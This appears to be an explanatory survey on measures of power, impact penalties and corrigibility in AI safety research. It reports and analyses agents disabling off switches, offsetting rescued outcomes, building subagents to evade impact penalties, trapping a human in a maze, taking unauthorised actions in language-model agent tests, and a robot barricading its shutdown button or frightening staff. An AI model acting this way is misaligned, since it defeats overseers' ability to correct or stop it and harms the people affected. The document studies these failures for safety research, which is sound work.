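These additions help with both test cases. If the driver would have worked on Saturday anyway, or works because he already knows what would happen if he refused, M is 0 but the strength of the second manager's power is still £5,000. Nagel wanted to modify Harsanyi's version further to account directly for anticipated reactions and the manipulation of information. He also saw pitfalls in how Harsanyi formulated the costs of power, and stressed that weaker parties influence stronger ones.

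The driver, for instance, could threaten to resign in the busiest week of the year. Harsanyi developed a separate game-theoretic measure for cases where each side can put pressure on the other. In *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations* (1962), he tried to extend the measures of the amount and strength of power to larger groups. The drawback of these refinements is that an observer needs to know what each side values, which Dahl's two probabilities don't require.

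An agent can also have power over someone by deciding what happens to them, even if they never change what they do. Riker reports a definition that covers this case, in which the sociologist Georg Karlsson measures A's power over B as the difference between the best and the worst reward that A can give B. A manager who sets the rota may have a lot of this power over a driver who works whatever shift he gets. Riker adds that the power to punish can come with less control over events, because it gives potential victims a reason to unite against whoever holds it.

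### Voting power

In a vote, people can have power over the result without having power over each other. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat own a company. Ann has 50 votes, Ben has 49 and Cat has 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. It can pass with the support of Ann and Ben, Ann and Cat, or all three.

The **Banzhaf index** counts how often each voter is *decisive*, meaning that a winning group would lose without that voter. Ann is decisive in all three winning groups. Ben is decisive only in the group of Ann and Ben, because when all three vote yes, Ann and Cat have 51 votes without him. Cat is decisive only in the group of Ann and Cat. That makes five decisive positions, so the index is 3/5 for Ann, 1/5 for Ben and 1/5 for Cat.

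The **Shapley–Shubik index** is based on the possible orders in which voters could join a proposal's supporters one at a time. In each order, the *pivotal* voter is the one whose votes bring the total up to the required number. A voter's index is the fraction of all orders in which that voter is pivotal. Three voters can join in six orders. Ann is pivotal in the four orders where she joins second or third. In the two orders where she joins first, the second voter to join is pivotal, which is Ben in one and Cat in the other. The index is therefore 2/3 for Ann and 1/6 each for Ben and Cat.

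Ben has 49 times as many votes as Cat but no more power on either index. Either of them can help Ann pass a proposal, but even together they cannot pass one without her, because they have only 50 votes.

The Banzhaf index is closely related to Dahl's measure, but it concerns influence over the result of a vote instead of another person's behaviour. To measure one owner's influence, suppose the other two each toss a coin to decide how to vote. If Ann votes no, the proposal fails. If she votes yes, it passes unless both others vote no, which has probability 1/4. Her yes vote therefore raises the probability of passing from 0 to 3/4. Ben's yes vote raises it from 1/4 to 1/2, a change of 1/4, and so does Cat's. Dividing each of these three changes by their total gives the owners' Banzhaf indices.

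The Shapley–Shubik index results from assuming instead that each proposal has a popularity, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and that each owner votes yes with that probability. Ann then has a 2/3 chance of being decisive, and Ben and Cat have 1/6 each. Under this assumption the owners tend to vote the same way, so Ann and Cat less often split and leave the decision to Ben.

Dividing by the total can hide a loss of power. The table compares the present rule with one that requires all 100 votes.

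| | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **51 votes needed** | | | |
| Chance of being decisive, with coin tosses | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **100 votes needed** | | | |
| Chance of being decisive, with coin tosses | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under the stricter rule, Ben's share rises on both indices, but he is decisive no more often than before if the others vote by coin toss. Ann loses power, and nobody becomes more able to change the result.

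A share may still be the right thing to measure if the winners have something to divide. Riker suggests that the pivotal position is attractive because the last person to join can control how the winnings are distributed. *Power Definition Paradox* describes Felsenthal and Machover's distinction between power as influence and power as a share of a prize. An owner who receives 90 per cent of the profits whatever she says at meetings has a large share of the prize but no influence.

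Riker also compared the Shapley–Shubik index with Dahl's measure for three people who have equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence each other. Each person has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3, but Dahl's measure is 0 for every pair. Riker concluded that such definitions describe different things, and doubted that a more general formula would reconcile them.

### Whether the voters' preferences should count

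Neither index depends on what the owners want. Suppose Ann likes half of all proposals, Cat always agrees with her, and Ben always disagrees with her. Ben's vote would matter only if Ann were in favour and Cat against, so he is never decisive. Cat is decisive whenever Ann is in favour, which is half the time, because Ben is then against. Ann is always decisive, because exactly one of the other two supports each proposal. The indices give Ben and Cat equal power, even though Ben has no power with these preferences and Cat has a considerable amount.

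Braham and Holler would count only the rules, which give Ben as much power as Cat. Someone drafting a constitution has good reason to do the same, because they don't know who will agree with whom in twenty years. The argument for also counting who agrees with whom is that Ben could have an index of 1/5 and still lose every vote this year.

*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004) gives a method for calculating both kinds of figure. The method compares the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome" that the player could have brought about instead, then averages this sensitivity over the situations that might arise. Ben's vote makes a difference a quarter of the time if the situations come from coin tosses, and never if they come from the preferences just described. The method makes it easier to see that the two sides are averaging over different situations, but it doesn't determine which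 situations to include.

The choice matters most when one participant can shape what the others want. If Ann picked Cat as a shareholder because Cat always agrees with her, a measure based on the rules leaves out part of Ann's power. A measure that takes Cat's preferences as fixed leaves it out too, because it doesn't attribute Cat's agreement to Ann.

### POWER when other players choose

In POWER, Turner and colleagues' average of the best value an agent can attain across many goals, other agents appear only as part of the surroundings. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, adapt it to games in which every player has goals of their own. They fix a strategy for each player, which specifies how that player would act under each possible goal. A player's POWER is then

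POWER = the average, over the player's possible goals, of the highest expected reward any action would bring, given the other players' strategies

Your POWER depends on the other agents' strategies. In a team project, for example, it is highest when your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest when they sabotage everything you try.

Stavrianos and Turner proved that in a *constant-sum* game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. The two sums are equal only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where every player is responding as well as possible to the others.

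Suppose two robots each pick the east or west aisle. The first gets a parcel worth 1 if they pick the same aisle, and the second gets it if they pick different ones.

| How they play | First robot's POWER | Second robot's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| both always pick east | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the first always picks east, the second picks at random | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| both pick at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

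In the top row the first robot wins every time, but the second also has a POWER of 1 because it could win every time by switching to the west aisle. When the second robot picks at random instead, its own POWER stays the same while the first robot's falls by half. A player's POWER depends on how the others play, so a player that plays better removes the others' chances to exploit its mistakes.

The proof starts from the fact that the best reward a player could get is never less than what the player actually gets. In a constant-sum game the actual rewards add up to the fixed total, so the best possible rewards add up to at least that total, and to more whenever some player could do better.

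Adam Shimi, commenting when the work came out, at first thought it formalized the obvious point that playing better in a game where not everyone can win leaves less for the others. Turner replied that he had expected the sum to be constant however the players acted, and had not believed the theorem at first. Shimi then became more enthusiastic, but noted that the definition creates a new problem, because calculating a player's POWER requires knowing what the other players will do.

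Turner acknowledged that the definition leaves out one important kind of power over others. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. POWER takes the other player's strategy as given, so it doesn't measure the ability to change that strategy by committing first. Dahl's threat to fail Jones depends on the same ability.

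### A slow human and a fast AI

To study agents that act over many steps, Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated a "human" and an "AI" moving around a 31-cell maze. Both were simple learning programs. The human learned its policy first, before the AI had learned anything, and kept it fixed from then on. The AI then learned the best response to that policy. Harris and Suo meant this to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people do that their behavior seems not to change.

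They repeated the training for many pairs of goals, with the human's goal drawn independently of the AI's. For each pair of positions in the maze, they calculated the average value each agent could expect from there. Then they measured the correlation between the two averages across all pairs of positions. A negative correlation means that positions good for the AI tend to be bad for the human.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
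|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even though neither agent had the goal of harming the other. In one comparison, with short-sighted agents that could share a cell, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it could move in more directions.

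Blocking had opposite effects at the two discount rates. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when next to each other, so both had an interest in keeping apart. Among far-sighted agents, the AI had the most POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to trap the human there. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above 0.9. A trapped human permanently loses access to the rest of the maze, which matters more to an agent that looks further ahead.

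Harris and Suo call the general pattern "instrumental misalignment by default". In earlier experiments on a three-by-three grid, they varied how similar the two goals were. The correlation in POWER was about −0.5 with unrelated goals and exactly 1 with identical goals. It reached zero when the correlation between the goals was about 0.2. That threshold depends on how the experimenters mixed identical and unrelated goals, so it is not an estimate of how well anyone must align a real system.

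The main weakness of the maze results is that each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so every cell has a new value for the human whenever the AI moves. This causes conflict even when the agents can walk through each other. If each agent cared only about its own position and neither could block the other, the human's POWER would depend only on where the human was, and the AI's only on where the AI was. The correlation across all 961 pairs of positions would be zero. The results for agents that can share a cell therefore show that agents with unrelated goals come into conflict when each cares about what the other is doing. The blocking corridor is better evidence of competition over something physical.

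The human in these experiments is also unusually helpless. If the AI kept to its policy and the human could learn a new response, the human would do at least as well in every position. Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on a handful of examples, and say the results depend fairly strongly on how the AI behaves while the human is learning. They did not measure whether the AI went to the positions from which it could trap the human, and it might not, because a position can have high POWER and still be a detour for most goals.

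### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Some measures make power rivalrous by definition. Shapley–Shubik indices always add up to 1, so one voter's index can rise only if another's falls. *The Power of a Coalition* defines the power of groups of players using information about their bargaining abilities and moral codes, and its definition makes every game constant-sum. Finding that one party's gain in power was another's loss is therefore not evidence about the world, since these measures allow no other result.

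When power is measured as the range of outcomes an agent can attain, the total across agents is not fixed. In Tarsney's pizza example, a group of friends all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but each has absolute power over the order because the others would go along with any toppings that one of them suggested. If three such friends instead chose the toppings by majority vote, each would have a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3.

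The friends could not all use their power at once to get different pizzas. Similarly, if two robots always pick the east aisle, each could be sure of getting the parcel by choosing the correct aisle, but they can't both get it. In both cases, the measure varies one agent's choice while holding the others' choices fixed, so it may count abilities that the agents can't all use together.

Others can also easily take away this kind of absolute power. Suppose one friend decides never to accept anchovies again. The others can no longer order them, so they lose some power. He gains none, because he could already have any pizza he liked. An agent can therefore disempower others without gaining power itself, just as Ann lost power under the unanimity rule without Ben or Cat becoming decisive more often.

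Rivalry is harder to avoid when agents want different things and will not defer. As Tarsney puts it, one person has the power to get a certain outcome only if others lack the power to prevent it. If Ann could guarantee that a proposal passed, whatever the others did, nobody else could guarantee that it failed. But it is possible that nobody can guarantee either result, so even here one agent can lose power without another gaining it.

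The constant-sum theorem covers the extreme case, in which the players' interests are completely opposed. If both players respond as well as possible, and something improves one player's position without changing the total reward, the other player loses exactly as much POWER as the first gains. People and AI systems are rarely in such a game, since both may gain from cooperation or lose from a fight. At the opposite extreme, Stavrianos and Turner suspected that players with identical rewards would all have the maximum possible POWER. This also requires that they coordinate well. For example, two robots might each get 1 when both go east, 0.5 when both go west, and 0 otherwise. If both are going west, neither can do better than 0.5 by changing course alone.

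*Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021) hypothesizes that between these extremes, POWER becomes scarcer as the players' goals become less aligned, but nobody has proved a general relationship. Whether one holds may depend on the environment as much as on the goals, since two agents with unrelated goals and separate resources need not interfere with each other.

Proving that POWER is scarce is not enough to show that agents tend to disempower others. One would also have to prove that most goals favour taking the scarce power rather than leaving it alone or trading for it, when other agents can resist and retaliate. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others is useful for a wide range of goals.

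## The requirement to limit changes in what can be attained

Designers can require a powerful agent to do its task without greatly changing what it or others could still achieve, even without proof that powerful agents tend to disempower others. For example, a warehouse robot may move pallets, but it should not wreck the lift while doing so.

Researchers usually turn this requirement into an *impact penalty*, a cost to the agent for changing what can be reached or attained, compared with a baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

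reward = R(s) − λ × d(s, b)

where R(s) is the reward that the designers specified for the present state s, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s differs from b, and λ sets how much the difference costs. A designer has to choose d, b and λ, and a poor choice of any of them can produce strange behaviour.

### Protecting goals that nobody has written down

Designers can usually say what they want an agent to do, but they can't list everything they want it to leave alone. Someone who rewards a robot for delivering parcels may not think to mention vases, wet paint or fire doors.

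*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a repeated process in which designers specify a reward, see what the agent does, and correct the reward. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken a machine that the corrected goal requires. The paper therefore proposes that the agent preserve its ability to pursue a range of other goals. The correct goal need not be one of them, because breaking the machine interferes with almost every goal that involves the factory, including goals nobody has thought of. In one of the paper's tests, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect. If the goals had been unrelated, the agent would probably have needed an enormous number of them before one happened to prevent it.

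The approach still relies on an assumption about values. As Lindner and colleagues explain, people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad than good. This assumption is reasonable in a tidy warehouse but poor after an earthquake, when people want an agent to change a great deal.

### Reachable states and attainable goals

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the states an agent can no longer reach. The reachability of state x from state s, written R(s; x), is 1 if the agent is already at x, and falls with the number of steps it needs to get there. In the undiscounted version, it is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. **Relative reachability** is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline state b:

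d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all states x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states.

Suppose a robot with a trailer must cross a room. The short route is worth 8, but the trailer will knock over a vase. A detour is worth 6 because it takes longer, and staying put is worth 0. The robot can be in any of ten positions, with the vase intact or broken, so there are 20 states. The robot can reach all 20 while the vase is intact but only ten once it is broken, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty for breaking it is 10/20 = 0.5.

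If the robot incurs this penalty once, the short route is worth 8 − 0.5λ. The robot takes the detour when λ is above 4. If there were no detour, it would still take the short route if λ were below 16. With any λ between 4 and 16, the robot therefore spares the vase when there is a detour but can still cross when there isn't. Krakovna and colleagues want the same flexibility for an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette.

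A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. But it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more. Relative reachability reduces this problem without removing it. With ten vases, breaking the first removes half of the reachable states, but breaking the tenth removes less than a thousandth of the original number. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would require information about what people value.

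**Attainable utility preservation** (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary* reward functions, which the agent does not pursue but must remain able to pursue. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a now and then acted as well as possible. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

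R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

The denominator prevents the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals and a discount rate of 0.9. One goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the vase is intact, and the other gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot spends at a charger, which is two steps away along the short route.

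| | Wait | Drive past the vase | Start the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it could get for an intact vase | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Most it could get for being at the charger | 7.29 | 8.10 | 6.56 |
| Total change compared with waiting | 0 | 9.81 | 0.73 |
| Change divided by 17.29 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

With λ = 6, the penalty is 3.4 for breaking the vase and about 0.25 for an ordinary step, so the robot takes the detour. Ordinary steps incur a penalty because they change how soon the robot could reach the charger. At a discount rate of 0.99, the penalty before multiplying by λ falls from 0.04 to 0.005 for starting the detour but stays at about 0.5 for breaking the vase.

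The size of the penalty depends heavily on the auxiliary goals. If each goal gave every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, a patient robot could expect its best state to be worth 20/21 with the vase intact and 10/11 with it broken. Breaking the vase would reduce the attainable value by only 1/22 on average, and λ would have to exceed 44 to make the detour worthwhile. This reduction is the robot's loss of POWER, the average value it can attain across random goals. POWER barely changes when the robot already has many options.

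Empowerment, the information-theoretic measure, would be less suitable for this purpose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy one object and replace it with another without changing its empowerment, because the number of distinguishable outcomes could stay the same. Relative reachability would still count the states that the agent could no longer reach.

### Choosing a baseline

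One objection to impact penalties is that an agent may block harmless changes made by people if the penalty's baseline is the starting state. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while an agent walks to a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, while agents with no penalty scored 0.8.

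The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt, the intact vase counts as a change for as long as it survives, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call *offsetting*.

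Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent an agent from rescuing a vase and then breaking it to cancel the effect of the rescue. The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything it has already done. It is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, because the intact vase then becomes part of the baseline.

This comparison can miss delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls, the fall is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures, one in which the robot acts and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

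Some offsetting is desirable, however. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not offset that penalty. An alternative is to return to the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the robot for every state in which its task is complete, so that it loses reward if it undoes the task. Lindner and colleagues object that large rewards of this kind could make the robot ignore side effects of the finished task. Many tasks also have no clear end, and a robot that continues to earn rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown.

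Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. A baseline of doing nothing then includes a crash at every moment, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, as Krakovna and colleagues note. "Follow the road" would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

### Penalising gains as well as losses

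Relative reachability penalises only losses, while AUP also penalises the agent for becoming better able to pursue its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If operators are about to switch off a robot, doing nothing will soon leave it unable to pursue any goal, whereas disabling the switch will preserve its ability to pursue all of them. Disabling the switch is therefore a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it.

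Even a penalty on gains can fail if it is calculated only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996. Disabling the off switch now is worth 250. Waiting is worth 249 if the robot can still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty before scaling is only 1. The penalty would be about 250 if disabling the switch were compared with a future in which the robot keeps waiting and operators switch it off.

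Penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only losses, because the penalty is meant to discourage harmful effects. Leaving gains unpenalised removes the protection against an agent disabling an off switch.

### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

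Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares. In each, an agent had a simple task and could cause one side effect. Except for the agent without a penalty, the agents in the table had perfect models of their worlds and planned nine steps ahead. By default, AUP used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, starting state | AUP, inaction | AUP, losses only | AUP, stepwise |
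|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Bumping into a person | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Disabling the off switch | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |

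The stepwise version of AUP passed all five tests, but Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass too if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains. The result therefore doesn't show that measuring impact by goals is better than measuring it by states. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, AUP and relative reachability both worked well with the stepwise baseline in the sushi, vase and crate worlds.

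The researchers designed each world to reveal a particular mistake, so passing shows only that a method avoids that mistake. The results also depended on implementation details. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without a model of its world, still disabled the off switch. Agents with the starting-state baseline disabled it in Turner and colleagues' test but not in Krakovna and colleagues' version.

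*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test, with randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The first agents trained on SafeLife did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then trained agents with AUP in SafeLife. The agents earned rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with how they would have developed on their own. SafeLife levels have billions of states, so the researchers could not calculate reachability between every pair. Instead, they trained a neural network on what an agent saw during random exploration to compress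 each view into one number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy levels | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, more green cells to disturb | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | about 75% | similar |

A simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state reduced side effects further on two of the tasks, but agents given this penalty earned less reward, and usually none in levels where cells appeared at random.

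These results are encouraging for such an uninformative auxiliary goal, but nobody knew why it worked. Four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, although adding goals had helped in the gridworlds. The main tests also used the same levels as training. In separate runs with a new level for every episode, side effects increased but remained below those of agents without a penalty.

### Language-model agents

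Language-model agents still cause side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a harmless request but also, for instance, deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. The success can reassure users and make them less likely to notice the damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and checked for unauthorised actions, such as contacting the wrong person. These occurred in 15.2 per cent of all runs and 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous tasks. Among models that completed similar shares of their tasks, the highest rate was 4.7 times the lowest, so some models caused far fewer side effects without being less useful. The study did not test a penalty for side effects.

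*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that existing impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because the measures require an agent to observe the state of the world. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this problem by replacing AUP's attainable values with scores from several *overseers*, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action.

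Overman and Bayati also adjust λ automatically. After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where α is the target rate of violations and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each action without a violation lowers it by 0.005. One violation is therefore canceled by 19 clean actions, which matches the target rate of one in 20. They prove that the long-run average loss won't exceed the target if the default action is always safe and the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

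Tests of the method used text adventure games with human labels for harm, deception and other ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table gives averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps.

| | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Penalty with a 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 |
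| Penalty with a 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Penalty with a 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With the 15 per cent target, violations fell by about two-fifths with no apparent drawback. In a coding test where the researchers had sometimes instructed the agent to sabotage its work, a 5 per cent target reduced the rate of harmful code from 55 to 5 per cent, but it also reduced the share of problems solved from 29 to 14 per cent. Always choosing the most basic solution would have solved 12 per cent.

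This supports AUP's method of comparing actions with a default more than it supports preserving attainable goals, because the overseers scored properties such as honesty and suspicious code. The guarantee also applies only to an average, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, where even one violation would be too many.

### Whose abilities count

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent could still do. Suppose a robot locks a storeroom and has the only code. The robot can still go in, so its own abilities hardly change and its penalty is almost zero, but the staff can no longer use the contents. If the robot gave its code to the staff and could no longer enter, it might incur a large penalty for giving up power. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises this objection to AUP, and Heitzig and Potham raise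 it to both measures.

**Non-obstruction** measures people's abilities instead. An agent is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set,

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

where V_P is how well people would do at P if they pursued it, with the agent switched on or off. Suppose staff want to send a parcel to one of three cities, and their chances of success are as follows.

| Destination the staff want | Robot off | Robot always chooses York | Robot follows the staff's label |
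|---|---|---|---|
| York | 0.8 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Leeds | 0.8 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Hull | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The robot that always chooses York obstructs anyone who wants Leeds. The robot that follows labels is non-obstructive for all three goals. A robot that raised the chances for York and Hull to 1 but lowered the chance for Leeds to 0.7 would fail the requirement, even though the average chance would be higher.

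The definition uses the plan people would actually follow for each goal. If a robot tricked the staff into writing "York" on every parcel, it would obstruct those who wanted Leeds, even though they could have written something else. Non-obstruction is weaker than a requirement to help, since a robot that did nothing would meet it. Non-obstruction is one reason to want corrigibility, because people who can correct an agent can often stop it from obstructing them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses non-obstruction formally alongside related conditions for keeping people in control.

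*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that side-effect penalties use inaction to measure change rather than to judge performance. Non-obstruction does use the off state to judge how well people do, so it is too lenient when the off state is terrible. If a warehouse would burn down without the robot, a robot that burned it down would be non-obstructive. Someone must also choose which goals count, since any robot obstructs the goal of never switching on a robot.

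The main argument for measuring the agent's own abilities is practical. The agent can estimate them without predicting how people would pursue every possible goal, and a broken lift is useless to both the robot and the staff. But measuring the agent's abilities instead of people's fails when the agent can keep an ability while taking it away from people, as in the storeroom.

### Passing the work to a second agent

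A penalty on one agent's abilities may not cover what another machine does on its behalf. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, generalizes this objection. Since the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions, for example by building a second agent that it does not fully control or by disabling some of its own abilities. A penalty meant to limit the power an agent has can then limit only its use of that power.

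The problem's severity depends on the design. With the inaction baseline, Armstrong finds that a second agent can get around a penalty on gains in ability but not one on losses. The gap therefore affects the part of the penalty meant to stop an agent from becoming too powerful. His earlier post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, argues that a second agent undermines every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline.

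One reply is that creating the second agent should itself incur a penalty, because the world would then develop differently even if the first agent did nothing more. In a comment on the earlier post, Armstrong answers that this penalty would have to be larger than the one for not creating the second agent. He also doubts that anyone can define a second agent well enough to write a rule against creating one.

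Armstrong's toy-world examples show that a low penalty is weak evidence that an agent has had little effect. He worked out the loophole himself, so the examples don't show that trained agents would find it. Non-obstruction closes this loophole because it counts losses to people whichever machine causes them, but someone would still have to predict those losses.

### Penalties that prevent useful work

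A penalty large enough to prevent harm may prevent the agent from doing its task. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could attain none of its auxiliary goals. The total change then equaled the denominator of the penalty, so the penalty was its full weight, λ, and the net reward was 1 − λ. Agents with λ above 1 therefore never finished. In SafeLife, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made agents more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving.

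Designers could start with a high λ and reduce it until the agent begins to do useful work. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this would always produce a safe agent. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes the future considerably, for example by altering the weather. An agent with a high λ would therefore do nothing, and if λ were low enough for it to act, the penalty might not distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. SafeLife is partial evidence against this worry, because AUP reduced side effects in its chaotic levels without stopping the agents from working.

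Other methods offer less protection than AUP to keep agents useful. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes one that puts the agent's task first and reduces side effects only within a fixed limit on lost performance. This keeps the agent productive, but it permits any harm that could be avoided only by exceeding that limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses the common practice of keeping a language model's behaviour close to that of an earlier version during training. This can reduce the risk from a badly specified goal, but it also limits how much value the system can produce.

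Lindner and colleagues expect more capable agents to have a stronger incentive to do nothing, because an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions in more detail will foresee more changes that would be penalized. Making an agent worse at prediction would also make it worse at avoiding accidents. They conclude that the penalty must distinguish harmful changes from harmless and beneficial ones, which requires some of the information about human values that impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

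## The requirement to accept correction

An impact penalty is meant to limit unforeseen harm. Once people notice that an agent is doing something wrong, they also need to be able to stop or change it. *Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to let authorised people correct it, modify it or shut it down. An agent's *principal* is the person or group it is meant to serve and take correction from.

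In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wanted an agent to leave its programmers able to alter it or switch it off, and preferably to help them. It should never manipulate or deceive them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Any new agents it builds should be corrigible too.

To study this on a small scale, they posed the *shutdown problem*. An agent has a shutdown button, and its designers look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

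1. If someone presses the button, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

These conditions are easy to meet for a machine that can't reach its own off switch, but hard to meet for an agent that can disable the switch, talk people out of using it, or build a second agent without one.

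### Why an ordinary agent interferes with the button

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a payoff of 10 from its task if it keeps running. If it doesn't interfere, the staff will press its shutdown button with probability 0.5. The robot could spend some time barricading the button, which would reduce the task's payoff to 9 and the probability of a press to 0.1. Or it could frighten the staff by driving at them, which would also reduce the payoff to 9 but raise the probability of a press to 0.9. The designers have to choose a payoff, c, for shutting down after a press.

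| | Expected utility | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 + 0.5c | 5 | **10** | 15 |
| Barricade it | 8.1 + 0.1c | **8.1** | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Frighten the staff | 0.9 + 0.9c | 0.9 | 9.9 | **18.9** |

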